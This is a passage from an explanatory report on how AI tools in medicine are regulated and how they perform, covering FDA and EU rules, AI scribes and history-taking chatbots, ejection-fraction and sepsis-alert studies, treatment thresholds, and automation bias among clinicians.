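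Several details make the grid harder to game. Adding "talk to your doctor" to a recommendation does not make it less directive. The FDA may rate software for patients as more consequential, because patients often cannot check the output. The agency would also consider how a long conversation might drift from general information to instructions. Sending everyone to the emergency department would count as a harm, so developers could not make a chatbot look safe just by making it cautious.

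A program's position would affect how much evidence its developer needs. The FDA describes standardised tests outside the clinic, followed by clinical confirmation. To confirm the results, a developer could run the software on past cases or on current cases with its output hidden from staff, use actors as patients, have clinicians judge the output in real cases, or conduct a prospective study. The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before a product is sold in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics strongly supports this trade, which would save its clients money. Lenz notes that the FDA has allowed for such a trade in earlier guidance but has been reluctant to make it in practice.

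The grid has no regulatory force because the discussion paper is neither draft nor final guidance. The FDA did not address whether it has the legal authority to adopt these ideas. Covington & Burling's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) adds that the agency did not explain how the grid relates to the three existing risk classes for devices, or how closely it would scrutinize devices in each region. Existing rules still apply, and in December 2025 the FDA used them to clear UpDoc, a narrow, supervised program with a language model.

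### After the comment deadline

Comments closed on 19 October 2026. The FDA had received more than 500, with widely differing advice, RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reported in *GenAI*. At the start of November, the agency was still planning to develop a policy (Reuter, 2026, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*). This may take a while, because the FDA published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, but key guidance took years longer, according to Covington.

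The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby whose members include device makers, raises the most detailed objections to the grid itself. Its *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports using two axes but finds the line between non-directive and action-directing information unclear, and asks for objective criteria and worked examples. The Chamber also warns that if requirements jump at each boundary, companies will design products to stay on the side with lower compliance costs instead of making them safer. Its members would benefit from lighter requirements, but the warning is plausible because a company could change "go to hospital now" to "people with these symptoms often need hospital care" and claim it was only providing information.

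Groups representing doctors and hospitals want the FDA to hold developers responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI devices, arguing that developers are best placed to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). This is a reasonable response to rules that rely on clinicians as a safeguard. A doctor can check a recommended antibiotic against the patient's allergies but does not have time to test a language model on thousands of cases.

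### Europe

Europe has no equivalent of the American exclusion for software whose basis can be reviewed. Under Rule 11 of the EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017, software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in at least class IIa, the second-lowest of four risk classes. It moves to class IIb if the decision could cause a serious deterioration in health or lead to surgery, and to class III if the decision could cause death or irreversible harm. An independent body must assess the manufacturer before software in class IIa or above can be sold. Like the vertical axis of the FDA's grid, the rule considers how much harm a decision could cause, but it largely ignores the horizontal axis, which is whether the software informs, recommends or acts. Read literally, the rule puts the Adviser in class III because the wrong antibiotic can cause death.

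Under European data-protection law, by contrast, it matters who decides. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are narrower for decisions based on health data, which generally require the patient's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. The Prescriber could well fall under Article 22 because it sends antibiotics without anyone's approval. The Adviser normally would not, because a doctor decides.

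A signature may not be enough, however, because European data-protection authorities expect the person involved to have the authority and competence to change the decision. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score when deciding whether to lend. By the same reasoning, a hospital whose doctors almost always follow a risk score might be making automated decisions, even though a doctor signs every order.

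### Intended purpose and actual influence

The SCHUFA ruling is unusual because it depends on what people do with an output. Most of the other rules depend on what the software is for, which the manufacturer largely determines. For example, US law requires that excluded software be *intended* to enable independent review, but not that any doctor carry out the review.

Suppose the Adviser's developer changes the program to show a ranked list of three antibiotics instead of a single recommendation. The FDA explicitly accepts prioritised lists, so the program no longer relies on the agency's leniency towards single recommendations. At one hospital, doctors open the guideline behind the list and often choose the second or third drug. At another, doctors are busy and nearly always choose the first. The software has the same legal status at both hospitals, but at the second it effectively chooses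 the drug.

Regulators have good reasons to start from a product's intended purpose. When they review a product before sale, they cannot yet observe how doctors will use it. The developer controls the design, label and marketing, but not how a hospital staffs its night shifts. If legal status depended on how doctors used a program, the same program could be a medical device on one ward and not on the next. Intended purpose is a workable way to decide which products need review, but it is much weaker evidence of who makes the clinical decision once a hospital has installed the product.

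The American rules do take some account of behaviour. The FDA's treatment of urgent decisions rests on an assumption about how people act under pressure, and the agency notes that developers may need usability tests to show that doctors can review a recommendation. The tests proposed in the discussion paper would also cover automation bias. But the monitoring it suggests after sale is to repeat the original tests, have clinicians review samples of inputs and outputs, and check whether performance drifts. These steps all examine the software, and measuring its influence on doctors would also require recording how often they change a recommendation, how often they open the explanation, and whether they catch wrong recommendations.

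## Gathering information

A machine that only gathers information affects the doctor's decision through what it passes on and leaves out. It doesn't give the doctor a recommendation to accept or reject.

| Task | What goes in | What comes out | What the clinician no longer sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharpening a scan | A grainy image | A cleaner image | Any faint detail that the software removed with the grain |
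| Retrieving and sorting records | The patient's whole record | A selection, in some order | Documents that the software ranked low or did not fetch |
| Compiling a medication list | Notes, prescriptions, pharmacy data, photographs of pills | One list of drugs and doses | Conflicts between the sources |
| Taking a history | The patient's answers to a chatbot | A summary, sometimes with the transcript | The patient's hesitations and tone of voice |
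| Recording a consultation | The sound of the conversation | A draft note | The exact words, once memory of the visit fades |

Software that goes on to measure something or calculate a risk has moved into analysis.

### Relevance depends on the diagnosis

Gathering information, by definition, involves no interpretation, but only the simplest versions of these tasks meet that standard. A program can sort records by date without medical judgement. Sorting them by relevance requires it, because the relevance of an old film or a past illness depends on what might be wrong with the patient, which is what the doctor is trying to find out.

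Dictation software types what the doctor says to it. An AI scribe listens to the whole consultation and drafts a note, so it interprets as well as transcribes, a distinction that *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* draws. A scribe can connect chest pain mentioned at the start of a visit with breathlessness mentioned five minutes later, and leave out the story about a grandchild's soccer game in between. Medical Economics (2026) describes this selection as the main advance over older voice-to-text tools.

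Even an accurate summary can influence what its reader looks at next. In *Exploring AI-Augmented Sensemaking of Patient-Generated Health Data*, Pakianathan, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) showed 16 health professionals a year of synthetic readings, such as blood pressure and sleep, with and without summaries from a large language model. The averages in the summaries were within about 4% of the true values. The summaries saved time but also anchored what the professionals explored next.

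### One missing drug

Suppose the woman with the cough went to a walk-in clinic a week earlier with a bladder infection and has been taking the antibiotic nitrofurantoin since. She mentions this to a program that interviews patients in the waiting room. The program is writing a summary about a cough, so it leaves out the infection and the antibiotic.

The doctor reads the summary, compares today's X-ray with last year's and correctly concludes that the patch is new. The CURB-65 score is also correct. Given these facts, pneumonia is the most likely diagnosis, so the doctor chooses a suitable antibiotic and the nurse gives the right dose. But the patient actually has a lung reaction that nitrofurantoin occasionally causes, with fever, cough and new shadows on the X-ray. The main treatment is to stop the drug.

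The mistake occurred even though every statement in the summary was true, and it may never be discovered. Nobody in the hospital knows that she takes nitrofurantoin, so nobody gives it to her and she recovers, which seems to confirm the pneumonia. She could fall ill again the next time a clinic prescribes the drug.

### Medication lists

Hospitals try to prevent such gaps through medication reconciliation, in which staff compile the best possible list of what a patient takes, compare it with what the hospital has ordered, and resolve the differences. Tabja Bortesi, Becerra and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Based Automation for Medication Reconciliation*, reviewed 94 studies that applied AI to this work, from a search in June 2024. They mapped its three tasks onto the first three of the four functions:

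| Task | Function | Studies that automated some of it |
|---|---|---|
| Compiling the list | Information gathering | 94 |
| Finding differences between lists | Information analysis | 2 |
| Resolving the differences | Decision selection | 0 |

The three core tasks do not include actions such as updating the list. The top row overstates how much has been automated, because most of the 94 studies automated only part of the compiling, typically extracting drug names and doses from clinical notes. Of the 72 that worked with free text, nine identified changes, such as a drug that a doctor had stopped. Ninety-three studies only developed a model on existing data, and one tested whether people could use the result.

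The zero also needs careful interpretation because the reviewers excluded tools that run purely on fixed rules, and an earlier review had found that about half of electronic reconciliation tools could already detect differences. Commercial products that nobody has studied would not appear either.

Tabja Bortesi and colleagues concede that their boundary is blurred. When sources conflict, whoever compiles the list has to analyse the conflict and choose. A pharmacy record may show that the woman collected nitrofurantoin while her family doctor's list does not mention it, and neither shows whether she took it. A program that prints a single list resolves the conflict without showing that there was one.

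### How much time AI scribes save

Researchers have tested AI scribes more rigorously than any other information-gathering tool. In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), a UCLA team randomly assigned 238 physicians in 14 specialties to use one of two scribes, Nabla or Microsoft's DAX, or to work as usual for two months. Note-writing time fell by 9.5% with Nabla relative to the control group (95% confidence interval 1.8% to 17.2%). With DAX the change was 1.7%, which could easily be due to chance. Physicians used the scribes in only about a third of visits, which probably diluted the effect.

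Use was higher in a University of Wisconsin trial, where 66 clinicians started using a scribe from Abridge in three randomly assigned waves. After removing a few extreme readings, Afshar and Baumann (2026) report in *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* that clinicians used the scribe for a median of 71% of notes and spent about 20 minutes less on notes per eight-hour day. Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial* gives the published figure as 0.36 hours, or about 22 minutes.

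Larger studies without random assignment point to similar time savings. After 1,809 clinicians at five American institutions adopted AI scribes, their documentation time per eight scheduled hours fell by 16 minutes relative to the change among their colleagues. One of the researchers, quoted in Mass General Brigham's *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time*, doubts that such modest savings fully explain changes in burnout.

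Clinicians tend to believe AI scribes save them more time than system logs show. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, most reported saving hours a week outside clinic, while the logs showed a saving of 13.6 minutes a day in note writing, even though the logs covered only frequent users. The pooled evidence is also weaker than the individual trials suggest. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, a systematic review, rates the certainty of the time savings as low, with an interval that includes no saving.

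### What the notes get wrong

Neither randomised trial measured errors well. The UCLA physicians said in surveys that they "occasionally" noticed clinically significant inaccuracies. The 7,966 notes scored in the Wisconsin trial averaged 4.44 for accuracy and 4.57 for thoroughness, apparently on a five-point scale and with a language model as the judge.

A language model may be a poor judge of thoroughness. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested whether eight designs of automated judge could score the flawed note lower in pairs that differed by one planted error. The judges succeeded in 79% to 94% of pairs when the error was something added or altered, but in only 50% to 63% when a fact was missing, and chance alone would give 50%. The Wisconsin judge was not among the eight, but people who have read the transcripts should confirm its thoroughness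 score.

The same team, led by Sebastian Fox of the AI evaluation company Composo, also audited three commercial AI scribes in *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026). They ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through the products and compared the 565 resulting notes with the transcripts. Two language models tried to refute each suspected error, and a third settled disagreements. At least one error survived this check in 31.3% of notes. Two clinicians then reviewed separate samples of these errors, and one upheld 20 of 21 while the other upheld 12 of 12.

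The largest group of errors concerned allergies and medication:

- A patient took ibuprofen for menstrual cramps, and the note listed nifedipine, a blood-pressure drug that nobody had mentioned.
- A doctor asked about allergies and got an answer, but the note recorded a prescription and no allergy status.
- A patient with chest pain gave an inaudible answer about allergies, and the note recorded an allergy to aspirin, which could lead doctors to withhold a standard treatment for a heart attack.

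One product often left out the diagnosis that the doctor had told the patient. Two wrote up telephone calls as if the doctor had examined the patient. These consultations were not part of live clinical care, but *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (2025) describes similar problems reported by physicians who use AI scribes in practice, including wrong immunisations and invented examination findings.

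The figure of one note in three depends heavily on the method. The scribes had no access to a patient record, and the rate falls to 24.8% without the invented names and dates that a record might have prevented. The standard of review matters far more. When Fox and colleagues replaced their strict instruction with a lenient one, the share of suspected errors that counted as real rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. The standard of review may also explain why omissions made up 23% of errors in their audit but 54% to 86% in earlier audits by human reviewers.

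Doctors' own notes are also an imperfect standard. Fox and colleagues used language models to compare 98 clinician-written notes with their transcripts and found at least one material discrepancy in every note. In the larger, British set, most of the discrepancies were missing facts. Still, AI does not necessarily match human note-takers. *One note in three* cites a comparison on five standard cases in which blinded raters scored notes from eleven AI scribes below human notes in every respect.

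### Chatbots that take the history

A scribe records a conversation that the doctor leads. A history-taking chatbot also selects the questions, so its task involves more judgement. AMIE, a conversational system from Google, chooses questions based on its current list of possible diagnoses and the information still missing. Doctors work in much the same way, but a detail can reach the program's summary only if the patient volunteers it or the current list of diagnoses prompts a question about it.

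*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested AMIE with 100 patients who had booked urgent appointments at a primary care practice in Boston. Each patient chatted with AMIE by text up to five days before the visit while a physician watched, ready to intervene. The physicians never had to stop a chat, though in one they corrected AMIE when it described a past operation as upcoming. Independent physicians later judged the medication history inadequate in one of 98 cases, the past medical history in two and the family history in four.

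These are good results, but the study had no control group, and patients needed a computer, good English and a single complaint. The judges also worked from the chats, so they could notice a question AMIE had failed to ask but not a drug the patient had forgotten to mention.

The doctors who then saw the patients described a shift from gathering data to checking it. Checking requires reading the material, but in 16 of the 60 surveys they returned, the doctors reported that they had not had a chance to look at the transcript or summary.

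The largest trial took place at two busy hospitals in western China, where patients often see specialists without a referral. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 2,069 patients to use a chatbot called PreA alone, to use it with help from staff, or to see one of 111 specialists as usual. Consultations averaged 3.14 minutes after PreA alone and 4.41 minutes without it, a reduction of 76 seconds, or 28.7%. Specialists spent about 11 extra seconds reading, which offset part of that reduction. Some of the work also moved to patients, who spent three and a half minutes with the chatbot.

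The trial cannot isolate the effect of history-taking, because PreA's reports also suggested diagnoses, tests and treatments. Of the 72 specialists who found PreA useful for decisions, 88% valued the suggested diagnoses and 78% the history. To check whether doctors had simply adopted the chatbot's conclusions, Tao and colleagues compared the groups' notes and found no systematic difference. This is somewhat reassuring, but many notes had blank sections, and similar notes do not show that anyone checked the history.

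Patients do not reliably notice gaps in the information a machine gathers. Tan, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation*, compared a structured assistant with a plain chatbot among 802 American adults. The assistant gathers only enough background to help patients prepare, not a full history. Clinicians rated 67.2% of its completed sessions as comprehensive, against 50.6% for the chatbot, but their ratings did not correlate significantly with how prepared the patients felt.

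### Checking means gathering again

Automating information gathering leaves the decision with the clinician and usually saves some time. A clinician can check a recommendation against the facts of the case, but a summary is harder to check because it often supplies those facts. A doctor might question a wrong entry for nifedipine if the patient has normal blood pressure, but nothing in the summary would show that the woman's nitrofurantoin was missing.

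Automated checking has the same problem. In tests by Fox and colleagues, rewording the judge's instructions did not make it useful for detecting omissions. Listing every fact in the transcript and then looking for each one in the note helped, but this amounts to gathering the information a second time. Even then, the two best methods caught only 25% and 37% of the notes with omissions.

People may do better, since the same paper cites an experiment with planted errors in which physicians caught omissions about as often as other mistakes. But those physicians were asked to review notes, while the specialists in the Chinese trial spent about 15 seconds on each report. A doctor who has just finished a consultation can compare the scribe's draft with memory, but a doctor who receives a chatbot's history can check it only against the transcript, if there is one, or with the patient.

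Repeating the whole interview would use up the time saved, so it is more practical for the doctor to repeat only the parts where omissions are common and dangerous, starting with drugs and allergies. AMIE reads its summary back to the patient for correction, and one of the reconciliation tools let patients confirm their medication list and add to it. Neither step helps if the patient thinks a drug is irrelevant, so the doctor still has to ask the woman whether she has taken anything else this month, for any reason.

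## Analysing information

When a machine only analyses information, the clinician receives a measurement or a probability and has to decide how far to trust it and what to do. A measurement is easier to check than a probability, because someone can measure again. If a program estimates a patient's risk of sepsis at 20% and she stays well, the estimate may still have been right.

### Measuring the heart

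The ejection fraction is the share of blood in the left ventricle, the heart's main pumping chamber, that leaves with each beat. It is usually more than half. Doctors use it to decide on drugs, surgery and devices. At about 35%, for example, they consider implanting a defibrillator, which can shock the heart out of a dangerous rhythm. To measure the ejection fraction by ultrasound, the sonographer performing the scan traces the inner edge of the chamber when it is full and again when it has contracted. Software calculates the volumes from the outlines, and a cardiologist checks and corrects them.

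*Blinded, randomized trial of sonographer versus AI cardiac function assessment* (He, Kwan and colleagues, 2023) tested whether AI could draw the outlines used to measure heart function. The trial randomly assigned 3,495 stored scans from a Los Angeles hospital to either the AI or one of 25 sonographers. Ten cardiologists then finalised the measurements without knowing whether the AI or a sonographer had made the first attempt. When asked to guess, they were right for 32% of scans, wrong for 24% and unsure about the rest.

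Cardiologists changed the ejection fraction estimate by more than 5 percentage points in 16.8% of the scans assessed by AI and 27.2% of those assessed by sonographers. Their corrections moved the estimate across the 35% threshold in 1.3% of the AI-assessed scans and 3.1% of the sonographer-assessed scans. The AI also saved sonographers about two minutes per scan and cardiologists about ten seconds.

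A low rate of correction could mean that the AI was accurate, or that the cardiologists tended to accept its outlines. They probably tended to accept the outlines to some extent in both groups. Their final values differed from the first attempt by 3 to 4 points on average, but from another cardiologist's earlier report on the same scan by 6 to 7 points. He et al. attribute the gap to anchoring, the influence of the first number a person sees. Blinding keeps the comparison fair, since neither group's outlines carried a label that might strengthen or weaken this influence. The final values in the AI group were also closer to the earlier reports, which the AI could not have influenced.

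The trial is good evidence that the AI made better first attempts than the sonographers, at least at one hospital, but weaker evidence that the final values were correct. In both groups, about half of the final values differed from the earlier report by more than 5 points, and the trial did not test whether patients did better.

A later trial, Kaiser Permanente's *The KP AI ECHO INSIGHT Study*, tested AI that drafts the whole report rather than estimating one number. According to the registry entry on Syfrah (2025), cardiologists reviewed drafts without knowing whether AI, a sonographer or a cardiologist had written them. The researchers counted a change as substantial if the final report differed markedly from the draft on any of six elements, including ejection fraction, chamber size and the severity of leaking valves. Cardiologists made substantial changes to 50.6% of AI drafts and 49.7%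 of human ones (O'Sullivan, 2026, *AI may help cardiologists review echocardiogram reports faster*). Finalising a report took 4.6 minutes with AI and 8.5 minutes without it. The cardiologists again could not tell AI drafts from human ones (Buzby, 2026, *AI-interpreted echocardiograms comparable to human reports, may halve reading time*).

The rate of change is much higher than in 2023, mainly because a change to any of six elements counted. The AI only tied with people this time, but it had a harder task. Grading a valve as severely narrowed comes close to a diagnosis, so drafting the full report goes beyond analysis.

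### Checking 85 measurements

Sonographers who use software to analyse echocardiograms spend less time measuring and more time checking. *Artificial Intelligence-based Automated Echocardiographic Analysis and the Workflow of Sonographers* (Sakamoto, Kagiyama and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in Tokyo in which four sonographers used AI on randomly chosen days. On AI days, an examination took 13.0 minutes instead of 14.3 and produced 85 measurements instead of 25. Each sonographer examined 16.7 patients a day, up from 14.1, but reported less mental fatigue.

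For nearly all types of measurement, the reviewers accepted the AI's value without significant change in more than 90% of cases. The main exception was the width of the left ventricle after it contracts, at 70.6%. The high acceptance rates are encouraging, but a sonographer has little time to check each value when reviewing 85 of them in less time than it used to take to produce 25.

The sonographers could inspect the software's outlines because it drew them over the images. *Reinventing the echocardiography workflow* (Heo, Lee and Chang, 2026) points out that some newer models go straight from the raw video to a result, such as a severely narrowed valve, without drawing an outline. A clinician can compare the result with their own reading of the scan, but cannot see where the model went wrong. Most risk predictions have the same drawback.

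### A hospital stay as a series of scores

Sepsis develops over hours or days. To build a program that predicts it, developers typically divide past hospital stays into short intervals. For each interval, they record the patient's latest measurements, such as temperature, blood pressure and laboratory results, and whether sepsis followed within a set time. The program learns which values tended to come before sepsis. On the ward, it calculates a new score every few minutes for how closely the patient at that moment resembles past patients who developed sepsis.

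Sokol and colleagues object that this turns a continuous process into independent predictions. Suppose the woman with pneumonia has a heart rate of 110, a temperature of 38.5°C and rather low blood pressure at six in the evening, all worse than at noon. The patient in the next bed is the same age and has the same values, but was much sicker yesterday and is recovering. A program that uses only current values gives both the same score, although she may need intensive care tonight and her neighbour may soon go home. This is a particular problem for sepsis because its definition requires that the patient's organs are working worse than before.

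Developers can reduce the problem by including earlier values or trends among the inputs. A screen that plots the day's scores would also help, because it would show hers rising and her neighbour's falling. An alert that appears whenever the score exceeds a fixed number does not show this difference. Sokol and colleagues, who argue more broadly against building medical AI around prediction, prefer models that answer questions about time, such as how many days remain before a patient needs critical care.

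### Sepsis alerts in use

The best-studied sepsis score comes from Epic, a company whose electronic record system many American hospitals use. The score's first version, released in 2018, did badly in independent tests. In one, it caught 33% of sepsis cases and 12% of its alarms were correct, according to *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*.

The model's predictions also seem to reflect doctors' suspicions. Its reported accuracy was 87% over the whole stay, but only 53% on data from before anyone had ordered a blood culture, a test for bacteria in the blood (*When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*). A doctor who orders a blood culture already suspects an infection, so a score that rises afterwards adds little to what the doctor knows.

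Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. It calculates a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes, using inputs such as vital signs, laboratory results, diagnoses and nurses' assessments. By August 2025, 731 hospitals used it. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) examined 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems, each of which had adjusted the model to its own patients. To compare the systems, the researchers found the score at which the model would catch 60% of sepsis cases in each one.

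| Health system | Score needed to catch 60% of cases | Flagged patients who developed sepsis | Median warning before clinicians showed suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 14 | 13% | 7.1 hours |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 29 | 26% | 3.4 hours |
| Emory, Georgia | 37 | 25% | 1.4 hours |
| MetroHealth, Ohio | 35 | 20% | 3.2 hours |

The new version outperformed the old one everywhere, and the warnings came early enough to be useful. (The last column covers only patients whom the model correctly flagged.) But at least 74% of flagged patients did not develop sepsis, and staff would have to handle or silence 21 to 35 alerts for each case that began within the next 12 hours. The model may also look slightly better than it is, because the study's definition of sepsis required a culture and antibiotics, and an alert can prompt a doctor to order both. Wong and colleagues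 doubt that this had much effect, because the recorded rate of sepsis did not change after the new model arrived.

A sepsis model's measured accuracy depends on how researchers count its alerts. Many studies use only the highest risk score from each patient's stay, or from the hours just before sepsis. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, did this for 31,951 hospital stays near Boston and found 6 false alerts for every true one. A randomly chosen patient with sepsis had a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it 86% of the time. When they evaluated the scores hour by hour, as clinicians would see them, there were 24 false alerts for every true one, and the 86% fell to 62%.

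Muting repeat alerts for eight hours lowered it to 53%, barely above the 50% expected by chance. An early false alarm could mute later alerts just as the patient was becoming ill. These hospitals used the general version of the model, which probably made the results worse. For locally adjusted models, Wong's hour-by-hour equivalent of the 62% ranged from 75% to 86% for sepsis within 4 or 12 hours.

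Whether patients get better care matters more than accuracy, but researchers measure it less often. In *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a review of alerts in emergency care, only three of 11 studies measured real-world clinical outcomes. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* describes two randomised trials. In one, with 598 patients, an alert in the record combined with an automatic message to a pharmacist cut the median time to antibiotics from 3.0 to 2.3 hours. Patients also spent slightly more of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital. In the other, at a Thai hospital, an alert raised the share of patients treated within an hour from 60.1% to 68.4%, but the median wait fell by only four minutes.

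The evidence on deaths is weaker. When clinicians responded within three hours to alerts from TREWS, a system developed at Johns Hopkins University, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower than when they did not. But the comparison was not randomised, and clinicians may respond fastest to patients who differ in other ways. After another hospital introduced a deep-learning alert for nurses, sepsis mortality fell by 1.9 percentage points (*Role of Artificial Intelligence in Critical Care Medicine*). That was a before-and-after comparison, so other changes in care could explain some of the fall.

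### When a score becomes a decision

An alarm that sounds at a sepsis score of 25 turns analysis into a decision about who needs attention now, just as the rule that admits everyone with two or more CURB-65 points turns analysis into a decision about admission. Epic suggested a cut-off of 25 for initial evaluation, but each health system chooses its own.

The right cut-off depends on more than accuracy. In 1975, the American physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer worked out how likely an illness has to be before treatment is worthwhile. Let H be the harm of treating a healthy patient, such as side effects, and B the benefit of treating a sick one, measured in the same units. If the probability of illness is p, treatment brings an average benefit of pB and an average harm of (1 − p)H. It is worthwhile if the benefit is larger, which happens when p is above the treatment threshold:

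$p^* = H/(H+B)$

Suppose a hospital uses an alarm for 10,000 patients, of whom 2% have a certain infection. The alarm has a sensitivity of 80%, meaning it sounds for 80% of the infected patients, and a specificity of 90%, meaning it stays silent for 90% of the others.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Not ill | 980 | 8,820 | 9,800 |
| Total | 1,140 | 8,860 | 10,000 |

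Of the 1,140 patients with an alarm, 160 (14%) are ill. If the benefit of treating an ill patient is nine times the harm of a needless treatment, the threshold for treatment is a 10% chance of illness, so the hospital should treat all of these patients rather than none. If each needless treatment counts as one unit of harm, treating them all gains 1,440 units and loses 980. With the same software and patients but a benefit only four times the harm, the threshold is 20%. Treating them all then gains 640 units and still loses 980, so it does more harm than good.

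The four health systems in Wong's study show how much this could matter. If the benefit were four times the harm, treating every flagged patient would be wrong in Michigan, where 13% of them developed sepsis, and right in Oregon, where 26% did. At MetroHealth, the expected benefit and harm of treating them all would be about equal.

The 14% is also an average across all patients who set off the alarm. Those who barely set it off are less likely to be ill than those with very high scores, so a higher cut-off might do better even when treating the whole group is worthwhile. Ideally, the alarm would sound at the score where the risk equals the treatment threshold. A hospital has to find that score in its own data, because an Epic score of 25, for example, does not mean a 25% risk.

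An alarm can also lead to a check instead of treatment. Wong and colleagues suggest that nurses could screen flagged patients at the bedside. A false alarm then takes up a few minutes and perhaps requires a blood test, which justifies a much lower cut-off. But those minutes add up, and staff who get too many false alarms stop responding. At one health system that used Epic's first version, staff acknowledged only 13% of alerts in 2023.

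Whoever sets the cut-off therefore decides how many needless treatments or checks are acceptable for each case caught. A vendor or hospital committee makes this value judgement before the doctor meets the patient. The same trade-off then applies to everyone, although a patient with failing kidneys may have more to lose from an unnecessary antibiotic. Doctors can overrule an alarm, although they do not always reject bad advice. However, they get no alarm for the 40 ill patients below the cut-off. If the screen also showed each patient's estimated risk, doctors could apply a different threshold, but they would have to look at patients for whom no alarm had sounded.

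## Recommending a decision for a clinician to accept or reject

When a machine recommends a decision, both the machine and the clinician assess the case, and the clinician makes the final decision. In principle, each can make up for the other's mistakes. Whether they do depends mostly on how well the clinician can tell good advice from bad.

### Ways to deliver the advice

The Adviser, the invented program that recommends an antibiotic for the woman with pneumonia, could present its advice in several ways:

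- Before the doctor's own judgement, at the top of her record.
- During it, alongside the film and the test results. Radiologists use ProFound AI's marks on mammograms in this way.
- After it, once the doctor has written down a diagnosis and a drug.
- As a pre-filled answer, in an order form that already contains the drug and dose.
- Only when the program is fairly sure. Otherwise it tells the doctor that it has no recommendation.

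All five require prior approval, so most classification schemes would treat them alike, but they differ in whether the doctor thinks about the case independently and in how much effort it takes to disagree. For example, a doctor can accept a pre-filled order with one click but has to find a better drug to change it.

### How many errors the clinician has to correct

Let *a* be the probability that the machine is right, *r* the probability that the clinician keeps right advice, and *w* the probability that the clinician replaces wrong advice with the right answer. The pair is then right with probability

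$ar + (1-a)w$

Suppose *a* is 0.90 and *r* is 0.95. Among 1,000 patients, the machine is right about 900 and wrong about 100. The clinician keeps 855 of the right answers and discards 45. If *w* is 0.40, the clinician also corrects 40 of the wrong answers, so the pair is right about 895 patients (0.895), five fewer than the machine alone. If *w* is 0.60, the pair is right about 915 (0.915), 15 more than the machine. The pair beats the machine only if the corrections outnumber the 45 discarded answers, which means that *w* must exceed 0.45. In general, the condition is

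$w > a(1-r)/(1-a)$

A better machine is much harder to improve on, as the table shows for a clinician who keeps 95% of right advice.

| Machine's accuracy | Share of its errors the clinician must correct for the pair to do better |
|---|---|
| 70% | More than 12% |
| 80% | More than 20% |
| 90% | More than 45% |
| 95% | More than 95% |
| 98% | Impossible |

In the last row, the machine makes only 20 errors in 1,000 patients, while the clinician discards 49 right answers.

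The pair also has to be right more often than the clinician alone. If a clinician alone is right 80% of the time, both pairs in the worked example are an improvement. But with a machine that is right 70% of the time, an *r* of 0.95 and a *w* of 0.40, the pair is right 78.5% of the time, which is better than the machine alone but slightly worse than the clinician alone.

The formula doesn't account for the tendency of *w* and *r* to move in opposite directions, since a doctor who questions every recommendation will correct more errors but also reject more good advice. It also leaves out the loss of skill over time, which lowers *w*. Finally, it counts all errors equally, although failing to give an antibiotic to a patient with pneumonia may do more harm than giving one to a patient without pneumonia.

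### Automation bias

Automation bias can lead a doctor to follow a program's wrong advice or to miss a problem the program doesn't flag. If the program mistakes an old scar for pneumonia and recommends an antibiotic, the doctor may prescribe it without checking last year's X-ray for the scar. If the program doesn't mention heart failure, the doctor may not look for it.

Relying on a machine can be rational, because if its advice is right nine times in ten, checking it changes nothing in 90% of cases. In *Automation complacency*, Janhonen, Saadeh and colleagues (2025) use the term "decision substitution" for cases where clinicians under pressure to work faster adopt a program's recommendations with little or no assessment.

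A doctor who accepts wrong advice might have made the same mistake alone, so the measured size of the bias depends on what the doctor's performance is compared with. In a 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious they looked. They saw suggested grades that they believed came from a new AI product, which the researchers had simulated. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, inexperienced radiologists graded 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The accuracy of very experienced radiologists fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

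Experience clearly helped, but these drops overstate the harm of bad advice. They are measured from the readers' scores with correct suggestions, which were probably higher than their scores would have been with no suggestions.

NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a later trial that made the same kind of comparison with a large language model. Researchers gave 44 physicians six invented cases and the option of consulting ChatGPT. One group received error-free suggestions, and the other received suggestions with deliberate, clinically significant errors. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, and the group given flawed suggestions scored significantly lower. All of the physicians had completed a 20-hour course in using AI, so neither training nor the freedom to ignore the chatbot was enough to protect them.

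### Pre-filled answers

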